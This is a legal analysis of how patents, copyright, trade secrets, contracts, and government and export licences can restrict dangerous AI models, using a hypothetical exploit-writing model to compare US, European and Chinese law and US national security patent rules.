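# Patent and licensing restrictions on dangerous AI models and capabilities

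## What commercial rights exist in an AI model, and what does withholding them mean?

Patent and licensing restrictions on dangerous AI are legal measures that limit who may own, use, sell or transfer an AI model because it could do serious harm. Some use intellectual property, as when a patent office refuses a patent or a developer lets others use its model only on stated terms. Others require government permission, such as a licence to send a model abroad. Legislatures and courts created nearly all of these measures for other technologies, such as weapons, medicines and ordinary software, and several questions about how they apply to AI are unsettled.

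A modern AI model consists of weights and code. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, often many billions of them. The code applies those numbers to an input, such as a question or a photograph, to produce an output, a step called inference. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes a weights file as a long series of entries that fix the values in each matrix of each layer. Anyone who has the file, suitable code and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

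A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Many of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, an engineer could use the same model as an attacker to find flaws and repair them.

### The instruments and their terms

Six legal instruments bear on a model. They differ in what they cover, in who grants them and in how long they last.

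| Instrument | What it covers | Who grants it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | A new and non-obvious invention, such as a method of training a model | A patent office, after examination | Usually 20 years from filing |
| Copyright | Original human expression, such as program code | Nobody; it arises when an author records the work | In the United States, the author's life plus 70 years; for work done for an employer, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first |
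| Trade secret | Information that has value because others lack it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret | Nobody; it arises from the secrecy | As long as the secret holds |
| Model licence | The uses of a model that its developer allows | The developer, by private terms | As long as the terms provide |
| Government licence | Permission to develop, sell or release a model | A public authority | As the statute or the licence provides |
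| Export licence | Permission to transfer an item or technology abroad or to a foreign person | A public authority | As the licence provides; in the United States, generally four years for dual-use goods and technology |

Patents and copyrights are exclusive rights, which let their owner stop others from using something but do not give the owner permission to use it. A company with a patent on a new medicine, for example, still cannot sell it until a regulator approves it. A trade secret is a similar but weaker right, because its holder can act only against people who obtained the secret improperly or broke a duty to keep it.

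When a patent office refuses a patent, the applicant may still build and sell the invention, and so may everyone else, because nobody holds a patent on it. The applicant loses only the chance to sue imitators or charge them a fee, so any effect on the technology has to come through the applicant's expected profits. Refusing a government licence restricts conduct directly. Where the law requires a licence, it is unlawful to go ahead without one, and a rival who developed the same thing independently needs one too.

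A model licence is also a permission, though a private one, and its force depends on what practical or legal control the developer has over the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can close a customer's account without owning any intellectual property. Once the weights are on someone else's computer, the company needs a legal right to restrict their use, and it is hard to say which right that would be.

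### Patents on training and inference methods

A developer can more plausibly patent a technique for training a network or running one efficiently than the model itself. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that learned weights are poor candidates for patents because they accumulate gradually, are hard to inspect and keep changing, whereas patent law is designed for a discrete inventive act that the applicant can describe.

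In the United States even that has been difficult. Section 101 of the Patent Act defines what is eligible for a patent, and the courts read it to exclude abstract ideas, including mathematics, which machine learning applies. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, held that patents on using machine learning to schedule events and draw up television network maps were ineligible. According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025), the Federal Circuit confined its ruling to patents that apply generic machine learning to a new data environment and disclose no improvement in the models. The Supreme Court declined to review the case.

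The Patent and Trademark Office has since moved the other way. In September 2025, one of its review panels decided *Ex parte Desjardins*, which concerned a method of training one model on a series of tasks. Networks trained this way tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The method adjusted the model's parameters to improve performance on the second task while protecting performance on the first.

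*Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025), the Office's memorandum to its examiners, sets out the panel's reasoning. The panel accepted that the claims (the numbered sentences that fix what a patent covers) recited a mathematical concept, but found that, taken as a whole, they turned that concept into a practical application. It found this because the patent application described an improvement in how the model itself operates, with less storage and a simpler system, and the wording of the claims reflected that improvement. A bare assertion of improvement would not have been enough. *Desjardins Decision Made Precedential* (Carey, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the Office's director, John Squires, made the decision binding on all examiners and on the Patent Trial and Appeal Board.

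The Board has followed it. JD Supra's *The recent expansion of patent eligibility for AI inventions before the USPTO* collects decisions including *Ex parte Mittal*, in which the Board accepted a method of retraining a model already in use. A further memorandum, from April 2026, covers the sworn statements that applicants may file to explain a technical improvement. According to Mondaq's *USPTO Patent Eligibility Guidance*, such a statement cannot supply detail missing from the original application, and the memorandum does not substantively change the examiners' instructions.

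*Desjardins* does not bind the courts, however, and they have stayed close to *Recentive*. Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) describes two Federal Circuit decisions from 2026:

- In *Columbia v. Gen Digital* (March), on malware detection, the university relied on technical improvements that the court could not find in the relevant claims. The court held the claims abstract at the first step of its test and sent the case back for the second, so the patents may yet survive.
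- In *Dental Monitoring v. Align* (July), on the analysis of dental images, some claims required training on more than 1,000 images. The court held that this did not help, since training on a particular kind of data is part of what machine learning is.

The *Dental Monitoring* ruling is nonprecedential, as Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* notes, so it does not bind later panels, but it is consistent with *Recentive*. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two more cases about the eligibility of computer-related inventions, according to Brachmann (2026), in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*. Four days later Davis (2026), in *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles*, reported that patent attorneys see better prospects for AI inventions but still find it hard to persuade the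 Office. An American developer can therefore obtain a patent on a specific improvement in training, though there is some risk that a court will later invalidate it. The invention must also be new, non-obvious and adequately described.

European law reaches a similar result through different rules. It excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting, but an invention that uses a model can qualify if it solves a technical problem and produces a further technical effect, as Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026) explains. None of these eligibility tests depends on whether the invention is dangerous, although some patent offices have a separate power to refuse an invention as immoral.

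### Copyright in weights

Most scholars who have considered whether copyright protects model weights doubt that it does. If it did, it would be the most convenient right for a developer that publishes its weights. Copyright needs no application, lasts for decades, and would bind anyone who copied the file, even without agreeing to any terms. Software licences rely on copyright for these reasons.

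Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt that copyright protects model weights. The first is that weights may lack a human author. The US Copyright Office requires that a human exercise creative control over a work and form its expressive elements, so it has refused to register images that users generated by typing prompts. It compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. A developer's control over its weights is at least as remote, because people choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the weights. The second reason is that the Copyright Act excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights do nothing except make a machine work.

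A respectable argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though no human can read it, and that someone who downloads a model copies the whole file rather than a functional fragment. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote by hand, so it derives from human expression. Weights are not translated from any such text. This answer is persuasive for most of a large model, but a developer who could show unusually detailed creative choices might still have a claim.

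Copyright probably does not protect weights as a compilation of the training data. The United States has no freestanding right in databases, and taking everything available on the internet is hardly a creative selection. The code that runs a model is a better candidate for copyright, but it is easy to replace, so owning it gives little control over the weights.

Later work tends to agree. McCabe, a former intellectual property counsel to technology companies, treats the exclusion of weights from protection as a deliberate boundary that leaves functional knowledge free for competitors. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also finds protection unlikely, but it relies on Henderson and Lemley for the point and so adds little independent support. It notes that there is no settled precedent. Scholars are therefore predicting how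 courts would rule, and a court could disagree.

In Europe, Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* also describes the functional nature of weights as a serious obstacle to copyright. It suggests the European Union's special right for database makers as an alternative. This right, which American law lacks, lasts 15 years and rewards investment rather than creativity. It is unclear whether a set of weights meets the legal definition of a database. Dreyfus describes the French position on weights as uncertain for lack of case law.

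A different dispute concerns other people's copyright. If a model has memorised a song or a novel, its weights may amount to a copy of that work, and the songwriter or novelist could then have a claim against whoever distributes the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the definitions in the American statute don't settle the question. European judges have disagreed about it. Brechtel, in *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, contrasts a Munich ruling that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics with an English ruling that Stability AI's image model stored no copies of Getty's photographs. Developers therefore have a reason not to insist that their weights contain protected expression, because doing so helps the authors who are suing the industry.

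### Secrecy and contract

Keeping the weights from outsiders is the most important practical protection for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. Under trade secret law, a company that guards its weights can sue an employee who takes them to a rival. It has no claim against a rival that reaches the same result through independent work or reverse engineering, and it loses the secret if it publishes the weights. McCabe leaves open whether any given set of weights qualifies as a trade secret.

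Contracts give vendors much of the control over a model that public law does not. McCabe shows how several ordinary clauses combine to do this. The vendor describes the model as a service, so the customer buys access and receives no copy. The contract gives the customer the output but defines output narrowly. Another clause reserves every right the contract does not mention, and use restrictions bar the customer from extracting the model or training a competing model on its answers. The vendor never has to claim that it owns the weights. McCabe objects that this gives companies an exclusivity that public law withheld on purpose, and he wants judges to examine such terms closely before enforcing them.

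A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload open-weight models with the licence altered or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may never have accepted any terms. How well use restrictions work despite this depends on enforcement. The developer of an open-weight model has little legal title to it.

### A model that writes exploits

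Suppose an American company trains a model that finds unknown flaws in software and writes working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and wants to sell access to security firms at home and abroad. It has also invented a training method that lets the model learn from failed attacks without losing earlier skills.

The company files two patent claims. The first covers training a standard model on a collection of known flaws so that it writes exploits. That claim would probably fail under *Recentive* and *Dental Monitoring* because it applies generic machine learning to new data. The second covers the training method without mentioning exploits, and has a fair chance under *Desjardins*. Ordinary eligibility law would thus tend to block the claim to the dangerous use and allow the claim to a general-purpose method.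 If the Patent Office refused both, the company could not sue a rival that copied the method, but both could still train and sell the model. Patent offices also normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so a late refusal could leave the method publicly described but unpatented.

If a court denied copyright in the weights, the company would lose a claim it might have brought against a stranger who passed on a leaked copy, but no one would lose the ability to run the model. Withholding trade secret protection would be worse for safety. An employee who took the weights to a competitor would have less to fear from a civil suit, though criminal law on computer intrusion might still apply. Both rights partly serve the public's interest in containing a dangerous model, and removing them makes copying easier.

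The company can refuse to license a model to a customer it distrusts, or forbid customers from using the model to attack systems they do not own. Because it controls the servers, it can enforce these restrictions by closing a customer's account. This stops that customer from using that model, but it does not limit the company's own use or the use of a similar model from another developer. If the company had published the weights, closing the account would also do little about copies already in circulation.

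If the government refused a licence, the sale or release itself would be illegal, for this company and for any competitor under the same law. Much would depend on how the law was written. If it required permission only for release, the company could keep using the model internally, and the law would not reach developers in other countries. Refusing an export licence would have a narrower effect. It would stop the company from supplying foreign customers to the extent that the rules cover weights or remote access, but the company could still sell to most customers at home. The American and Chinese measures of 2026 bear on the question of what the rules cover.

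Either refusal of permission would also apply to security firms. A bank's engineers would be unable to use the model to find holes in the bank's software before a thief did.

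## When can a patent office refuse an invention as harmful or immoral, and does that reach AI?

Patent offices in Europe and China can refuse an invention because its use would endanger the public or offend accepted morals. American examiners once had a similar power but have largely lost it. The European and Chinese rules apply to AI as to other technologies. Their reach is limited because examiners judge the use that an application describes, and most dangerous AI methods also have a legitimate use that the applicant can describe instead.

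### The European test

The European Patent Office examines applications for most of Europe under a treaty, the European Patent Convention. Article 53(a) bars patents on "inventions the commercial exploitation of which would be contrary to 'ordre public' or morality". *Ordre public* is a French legal term for basic public interests such as safety and social order. Exploitation is not contrary to *ordre public* or morality "merely because it is prohibited by law or regulation" in some or all member countries.

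The Office's Boards of Appeal, which review its decisions, explained the test in two well-known cases. The European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.4 dated 21 February 1995* (1995) concerned crops with an added gene for resistance to a weedkiller. Lawyers call it *Plant Genetic Systems*, after the patent's owner. The European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.8 dated 6 July 2004* (2006), or *OncoMouse*, concerned mice with an added gene that made them prone to cancer. Read with the Office's guidelines, the decisions take an examiner through five steps:

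1. Work out what commercial exploitation of the invention would involve. In *OncoMouse* the Board held that the morality of making an invention, or of patenting it, is irrelevant.
2. Ask whether that exploitation would be contrary to ordre public or morality. In *Plant Genetic Systems* the Board took ordre public to cover public security, people's physical integrity and the environment, and gave terrorism as an example of a breach. Morality means the standards of conduct that European culture conventionally accepts.
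3. Do not treat national law as the answer. A ban does not prove that exploitation is contrary to ordre public, and permission does not prove that it is acceptable.
4. Ask whether the invention also has an acceptable use. If it does, the mere possibility of abuse is no ground for refusal.
5. If the evidence shows a real harm, weigh it against the invention's usefulness.

The fourth step comes from *Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality*, in the 2024 edition of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners. Examiners should expect to object only in "rare and extreme cases", and should ask whether the public would probably find the invention so abhorrent that a patent on it would be inconceivable. The guidelines' example is the anti-personnel mine.

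### Weighing harm against usefulness

Harvard applied for the OncoMouse patent in June 1985, and its first claims covered any non-human animal with the cancer gene. The Office's examiners refused the application on other grounds and thought patent law was the wrong place to settle the moral question. In 1990 a Board of Appeal told them to consider that question, mainly by weighing the animals' suffering and possible risks to the environment against the invention's usefulness to mankind. The Office granted the patent in 1992, and seventeen opponents challenged it.

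While the challenge was pending, the Office adopted a more specific rule for genetically modified animals, which bars a patent if the modification is likely to make the animals suffer and brings no substantial medical benefit. In 2004 the European Patent Office's Board held that both the suffering and the benefit need only be likely, and that the benefit must come from the same kind of animal that suffers. By then Harvard was claiming all rodents. xepc.eu's *Difference from test under Rule 28(d) EPC*, a copy of the Office's summary of its case law, explains that this claim failed because the patent showed likely suffering for rodents in general but no likely medical benefit across them. A claim to mice alone survived, passing both this test and the broader weighing test from 1990, under which the Board could consider environmental risks, alternatives to using animals, and non-medical benefits.

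The moral objection narrowed Harvard's patent without defeating it. The Board ruled 19 years after the application, with less than a year left of the normal 20-year patent term, and called the delays in the opposition proceedings "quite appalling". A patent on an AI training method would probably have lost its commercial value long before then.

*Plant Genetic Systems* shows how much evidence an objector needs. Greenpeace opposed the patent and relied partly on opinion surveys. In one, 82% of Swedish farmers opposed genetic engineering, and in another, 69% of Swiss respondents opposed patents on animals and plants. The European Patent Office's Board gave the surveys little weight, since results depend on the questions and the sample and need not reflect deeply rooted norms. Greenpeace also argued that the crops could become weeds, pass their resistance to other plants and damage ecosystems.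 The Board accepted that this might happen, but it required a threat that was "sufficiently substantiated" when the Office decided. Greenpeace's scientific papers described only possible hazards, so the Board had no substantiated harm to weigh against the benefits. The Board did reject the claims to whole plants, but only because they covered plant varieties, which a separate provision excludes.

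An applicant therefore does not have to show that an invention is safe. The law presumes that an invention is patentable, and whoever objects must supply the evidence.

In *OncoMouse* the Board assessed the moral objection as of the date Harvard filed, and it allowed later evidence only if that evidence bore on the position at that date. This would cause difficulty with AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. If a training method looked harmless when the company filed, and a larger model trained with it turned out years later to be good at breaking into computers, an opponent would have to argue that the danger already existed at filing.

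### What international trade law permits

A country cannot avoid these difficulties by declaring all AI unpatentable. Article 27 of the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) requires members of the World Trade Organization to make patents available "in all fields of technology" and forbids discrimination between fields. McMahon concludes in *Patents, Governance and Control* that a member cannot refuse patents on a whole area of technology.

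Article 27(2) allows a narrower exclusion. A member may refuse to patent an invention if it must prevent the invention's commercial exploitation in its territory to protect ordre public or morality, which includes protecting life and health and avoiding serious damage to the environment. As under the European rule, a member cannot exclude an invention merely because domestic law prohibits its exploitation.

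Under the necessity condition, a country that refused patents on models that write exploits but let any company sell the models would have trouble arguing that it needed to prevent their commercial exploitation. It is less clear whether a sales ban must actually be in force, since the text requires only that prevention be necessary. Either way, a patent exclusion is easier to defend under TRIPS if the country also restricts sale or use.

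The country would also have to define what it was excluding. McMahon makes the same point about adding categories to the European list of things that are not inventions. An exclusion for "models that can find software flaws" would cover ordinary security products, and narrowing it to "models intended for crime" would leave it covering almost nothing that anyone would try to patent.

Article 73 of TRIPS contains a security exception. A member may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It may also take action it considers necessary to protect those interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or takes place during a war or another emergency in international relations. The article also allows members to act on their duties under the United Nations Charter.

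The arms clause might cover a cyberweapon that a company develops for an army. A general-purpose model sold to businesses fits the exception poorly unless there is an emergency. The exception is therefore a stronger basis for keeping particular inventions secret than for a standing ban on patents for a class of civilian software.

### The United States

American law requires an invention to be useful, and judges once took that to include a moral condition. This doctrine, known as moral utility, began with *Lowell v. Lewis* (1817), a dispute over a water pump. Justice Joseph Story told the jury that a useful invention must not harm the well-being or morals of society. His examples of unpatentable inventions were ones "to poison people, or to promote debauchery, or to facilitate private assassination". Taylor, in *Immoral Patents*, notes that the remark did not affect the outcome, because nobody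 thought the pump harmful. Judges still followed it well into the twentieth century.

*Splicing Morality and Patent Law* (Ho, 2000) reports that courts applied the moral utility requirement mostly to gambling machines and frauds. In 1977, the Patent Office's appeal board held in *Ex parte Murphy* that a gambling machine could be patentable and that the Office should not be setting moral standards. In 1988, a federal court in Texas declined to find that a radar detector lacked utility, although its main purpose was to help drivers evade the police. In *Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang* (1999), a case about a drinks dispenser designed to mislead customers, the Federal Circuit held that the capacity to deceive people did not make an invention unpatentable, and that Congress could exclude such inventions if it wished.

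The Patent Office tried to revive the doctrine once, in 1998. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist, and Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, had applied for a patent on embryos that mixed human and animal cells, hoping to stop anyone from making them. Ho recounts that the Office announced that such inventions might fail the moral part of the utility requirement, and its commissioner promised that there would be no patents on "monsters". But the Office rejected the application on a different ground, that the claims covered a human being. Congress wrote that exclusion into statute in 2011.

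Morality now plays no meaningful role in American patent examination, according to a comparison of the two systems on Mondaq. Apart from the human-organism rule and a separate national security exclusion for atomic weapons, American examiners cannot refuse an invention because it is dangerous. The Office should grant a claim to an AI attack method if it is new, non-obvious, properly described and more than an abstract idea.

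### China

China has gone furthest in applying a moral exclusion to AI. Article 5 of its Patent Law bars patents on inventions that break the law, offend social morality or harm the public interest. According to *Analysing China's stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications* (Xu, 2026), examiners used to refuse patents under this article mainly when a product, or the way of making it, was itself a crime or led directly to one, as with counterfeit money, gambling machines and methods of forging documents. Not every breach of a legal rule was enough. Examiners also refused patents on human cloning and on products that might disable people.

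The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), which examines Chinese patents, added AI to its examination guidelines through an order, *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定* (2025), that took effect on 1 January 2026. China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) translates the order. Under a new section, examiners are to refuse an application involving algorithms under Article 5 if the way the invention collects data, manages labels, sets rules or makes recommendations is unlawful, immoral or against the public interest. The guidelines then give two worked examples.

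The first example is a system for selling mattresses. Cameras in a shop identify customers by their faces, and software analyses their behaviour to learn which mattress they prefer. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows such cameras in public places only for public safety, unless the person separately consents. The application did not show that the customers knew about the cameras, so the guidelines treat the invention as unlawful.

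The second is a method of training a self-driving car to decide whom to hit when it cannot avoid a collision. The model takes pedestrians' age and gender as inputs. The guidelines reject it as contrary to social morality, on the ground that all lives have equal value, and add that it would entrench bias and undermine public trust.

The mattress example appears to extend the older practice, since the objection is based on a breach of data protection law and not on a crime. In Europe, such a breach would not be enough by itself to refuse a patent. But Xu advises applicants to describe how the system asks people for consent, state that the data come from a legitimate source, and avoid discriminatory labels. This advice suggests that careful drafting could meet many of these objections. A patent office does not inspect the finished product to check that it works as the application describes.

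Neither example involves a capability that could cause large-scale harm. The public-interest ground is broad enough to cover such a capability. A claim that openly described breaking into other people's computers would probably have failed under the older practice too. The European Patent Office's *China Patent Examination Guidelines 2026* presents the revision as part of a strategy to strengthen intellectual property protection, with clearer standards for AI applicants, so it was not an attempt to discourage AI patents in general.

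### Practices that the EU AI Act bans

The European Union bans some uses of AI but has no equivalent of the new Chinese section. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited practices including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or surveillance footage. The Act justifies these bans on grounds of human dignity, freedom, equality and democracy. Ordre public protects much the same values, so one might expect the European Patent Office to refuse any invention that carries out a banned practice.

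In *The patentability of prohibited practices in the field of AI* (October 2025), Engel and Faber argued that the European Patent Office should not automatically refuse a patent because the EU's AI Act bans a practice. Engel is a legal scholar at Heidelberg University and Faber works at a patent law firm. Under Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, a legal prohibition is not enough on its own to justify refusal. They argue that if a ban leaves some uses of an invention lawful, it cannot amount to a general verdict that exploiting the invention is immoral. Most of the AI Act's bans leave such uses, because its articles or explanatory recitals contain exceptions. An invention within one of those exceptions may also be useful, which counts in its favour when the Office weighs harm against benefit.

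Facial-image scraping is the hardest case for them because the ban on it has no specific exception. They rely instead on the Act's general exemptions for scientific research and product development. These exclude some work from the Act, so a scraping invention could still have a lawful use.

This part of the argument is weaker because Article 53(a) concerns commercial exploitation, whereas much of what the exemptions protect happens before anything reaches the market. Engel and Faber answer that some exempt research would still count as commercial exploitation in patent law. An example might be a company selling a scraping tool to a university laboratory. That is possible, but the lawful use would be small compared with the unlawful use. Engel and Faber could also point out that the European Patent Convention has members outside the EU, such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where the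 AI Act is not domestic law.

They want examiners to judge each application individually, based on the intended use it objectively discloses. An application whose only described use is a mass database of strangers' faces could still be refused. They also expect applicants to add disclaimers, which give up the forbidden part of a claim.

### A claim to an autonomous cyberattack

Article 5 of the AI Act does not mention cyberattacks, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose the company with the exploit-writing model develops a method for an AI agent to attack a network without human help. The agent scans the network, finds a flaw, writes an exploit, takes control of a machine and moves on to the next. The company could claim this method in Europe in at least three ways.

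The company could claim a method of extorting money from the network's owner. This claim should fail because the only use it covers is criminal and threatens public security. In *Plant Genetic Systems*, the European Patent Office's Board accepted that no patent may cover an invention directed to the destructive use of a technology. The company might reply that a military could lawfully use the same method against an enemy. That reply is unlikely to succeed, because some armies use anti-personnel mines and the guidelines still give these mines as the obvious example of an unpatentable invention.

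The applicant could claim the same steps as a method of testing a network with the owner's permission. Banks and governments pay for such tests, so the invention has an acceptable use, and the possibility of abuse would not justify refusing a patent.

The company could instead claim the steps without mentioning permission, so that the claim covers both the test and the crime. An examiner following Engel and Faber would read the rest of the application to see what the company intended. If a worked example described extortion, the examiner could object, and the company could delete the example or disclaim unauthorised use. The patent office would then probably grant the patent if it met the ordinary requirements.

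The computer performs the same operations in all three versions. Article 53(a) bars a patent only on the openly criminal version, and a criminal gang has no use for a patent on an extortion method because it could hardly sue others for infringement.

Article 53(a) also does little about the danger of publishing the method. It once covered inventions whose "publication or exploitation" would be contrary to ordre public, but a revision agreed in 2000 left only commercial exploitation. For a detailed attack method, publication may be the more serious risk, and governments deal with it mainly through secrecy orders.

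### Should patent offices judge morality at all?

Some scholars think patent offices give up too easily on refusing patents for moral reasons. Acosta (2024), in *On value-laden patents*, describes a device for derailing trains that two Spanish patent examiners mentioned in an interview. The application called it a security system for stations, on the theory that derailing a runaway train would do less damage than letting it crash into a station. The examiners had moral objections but felt they had to grant the patent. An AI attack method that its inventor presents as a security test would put an examiner in much the same position.

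Acosta wants patent offices to have ethics committees, as hospitals and universities do. Bioethicists would advise examiners, help them see through euphemistic language and review inventions that might harm society. Members of the public could also sit on the committees. Acosta argues that opposition after grant is an inadequate safeguard because it relies on campaign groups to notice the patent, afford the litigation and meet a heavy burden of proof. The histories of *OncoMouse* and *Plant Genetic Systems* support this. McMahon also finds that patent law treats ethical questions more superficially than medical law does. She expects that the current European approach would allow patents on hypothetical AI systems with something like consciousness.

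The usual reply is that a patent only lets its owner exclude others, so the harm comes from use, which other laws govern. One of Acosta's two answers is that patent holders do not need a law authorising them to use their inventions, so use is the normal consequence of a patent. This argument is weak, because people without patents do not need such a law either.

Examiners can foresee at least some of what people will do with an invention, because the applicant has to show that it has an industrial use. Article 53(a) already depends on this foresight, since it requires examiners to judge exploitation that has not yet happened.

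Opponents of moral review also doubt that examiners are competent to do it. In *Plant Genetic Systems*, the European Patent Office's Board drew a comparison with new medicines. Patent offices usually grant drug patents based on laboratory or animal data, before anyone has tested the drug in people, so the regulator that later decides whether to allow the drug has much better evidence about its risks.

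The comparison holds for AI, perhaps more strongly. A patent application describes a method, but the danger of the resulting model depends on the computing power and data the developer uses and on the model's safeguards. Evaluators learn about these factors by testing the trained model. An ethics committee that saw only the application could recognise the danger of the train derailer, but it could say little about a general training method that might later produce a dangerous model.

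Another question is who should make moral judgements on the public's behalf. Taylor thinks American patent law might reasonably exclude some immoral inventions, but wants Congress, not judges or the Patent Office, to specify which ones. Acosta counters that governments negotiate much of patent law in international bodies, with less democratic control than domestic legislation, and suggests citizen members as a partial remedy.

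The sceptics have the better case on dangerous AI, because a regulator can test the model and bind every developer, including those who never apply for a patent. This assumes that a regulator exists. The Board in *Plant Genetic Systems* could point to European directives that required approval for genetically modified crops, even for small field trials, but many countries have nothing comparable for AI models. That gap is a reason to create a regulator, since patent examiners have no means of doing its work.

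The moral exclusion can still be worth keeping because, as Engel and Faber explain it, a public authority should not use an official act to protect an invention that contradicts fundamental legal and ethical principles. That reason justifies refusing a patent on automated extortion even if the refusal prevents no extortion. Whether refusing many such patents would discourage dangerous research is a separate question.

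## How has national security law withheld patents?

Two American laws block patents for national security reasons, though neither mentions AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to every field of technology. If a defence agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An applicant who discloses it anyway can go to prison, so a secrecy order goes further than a bar on patents.

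### Patents on atomic weapons

Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* describes how the American government tried to secure a patent monopoly over the whole field of atomic energy during the Second World War. This was one of several ways it planned to control the technology after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned private patents on much of the field. The 1954 Act lifted most of the ban but kept it for weapons.

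The present rule is in section 2181 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, and has three main parts:

- Nobody can patent an invention that is "useful solely" in an atomic weapon. Congress also revoked existing patents of this kind and provided for compensation.
- A patent on any other invention gives its owner no rights to the extent that someone uses the invention in an atomic weapon.
- Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using atomic energy must report it to the government within 180 days of realising this, unless a patent application already describes it.

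Section 2187 of the U.S. Code lets inventors claim money for some of what they lose. The owner of a revoked patent can seek just compensation. An inventor with no right to compensation or a royalty, such as the inventor of a new weapon component, can apply for an award if they reported the invention as the law requires. The government decides whether to grant one, taking into account the invention's usefulness, novelty and importance, its actual use, and how much of the research the government funded. Claims expire after six years.

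For nuclear inventions outside weapons, Congress left the patents in place but limited the owner's power to refuse other companies. Section 2183 of the U.S. Code let a company ask the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of the field, for a licence to use someone else's patent. The Commission had to hold a hearing within 60 days. It could grant the licence only if it found that:

1. the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy;
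2. the licence was of primary importance to the applicant's work;
3. that work was of primary importance to the purposes of the Act; and
4. the owner would not license the patent on reasonable terms.

The owner received a reasonable royalty but could not get a court order to stop the licensed use. Congress meant the power to be temporary but postponed the cut-off date four times. The section now covers only patents whose owners applied before September 1979, so it has little or no remaining effect. Courts still have a narrower power to order licensing when the owner of a nuclear patent has intentionally used it to break antitrust law.

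These compulsory licences spread nuclear technology to more companies. They were open only to companies that had, or were seeking, the government's permission for the nuclear work itself. The government used that permission to control who could handle nuclear material, and it used patent law to stop one permitted company from shutting out another.

### What "solely" does to a dual-use invention

Judge Miller (1980), in *In re Brueckner*, explained how the weapons rule treats an invention with both military and civilian uses. The applicant had designed a nuclear fusion pellet with a small core of hydrogen fuel, wrapped in uranium and a lighter metal, that a laser heats. Engineers hoped to generate power with such pellets, but the examiner showed that people had mainly used them to develop weapons.

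The Patent Office's appeal board refused the patent. Another section of the Act defines an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is use as a weapon or in developing one. The board reasoned that the pellet met this definition, and that an invention useful only in such a pellet was therefore useful only in an atomic weapon.

The appeal court reversed the decision. It held that even if the pellet counted as an atomic weapon, the Office still had to ask whether the invention was useful *solely* in one. The Office did not dispute that the invention had other uses, so the ban did not apply. The examiner had suggested limiting the claims to peaceful purposes to avoid the ban, but the court thought this unnecessary because the Act already removes the owner's rights over any use in weapons.

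The Department of Energy, which had taken over much of the Commission's work, supported the applicant. It argued that the board had in effect replaced "useful solely" with "principal purpose", and that Congress intended dual-use inventions to be patentable for their other uses.

A similar rule for cyberweapons would block very few patents. If Congress barred patents on inventions useful solely for breaking into computers without permission, the company with the exploit-writing model could still patent its training method, because banks would use the model to test their own systems. A ban based on an invention's main use would block more, but an examiner would have to identify that use from an application, often before anyone had used the invention. The examiner in *Brueckner* could at least point to how people had used similar pellets.

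Removing the owner's rights over harmful uses would also make less sense for AI than for nuclear weapons. It keeps private patents from obstructing the government's nuclear weapons programme, but for AI cyber capabilities it would stop a company from suing a criminal who infringed its patent.

### How a secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act does not depend on whether an invention has a peaceful use. The test is whether disclosure would harm national security, so a dual-use invention can receive an order. The procedure runs as follows:

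1. **Screening.** Patent Office staff check new applications for sensitive subject matter. They report applications on atomic energy to the Department of Energy under a separate rule, which BlueIron IP's *§2104.01 Barred by Atomic Energy Act* reproduces from the examiners' manual.
2. **Referral.** If disclosure might harm national security, the Office lets the defence agencies inspect the application.
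3. **Order.** If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the Commissioner for Patents "must issue a secrecy order", according to the Office's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The Commissioner has no discretion to refuse.
4. **Effect.** The Office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while the order lasts, and the applicant may not disclose the invention without permission. Examination can continue, but only up to the point where the Office would otherwise allow the patent.
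5. **Renewal.** An order lasts one year. The Office renews it for another year each time the agency confirms that the national interest still requires secrecy.
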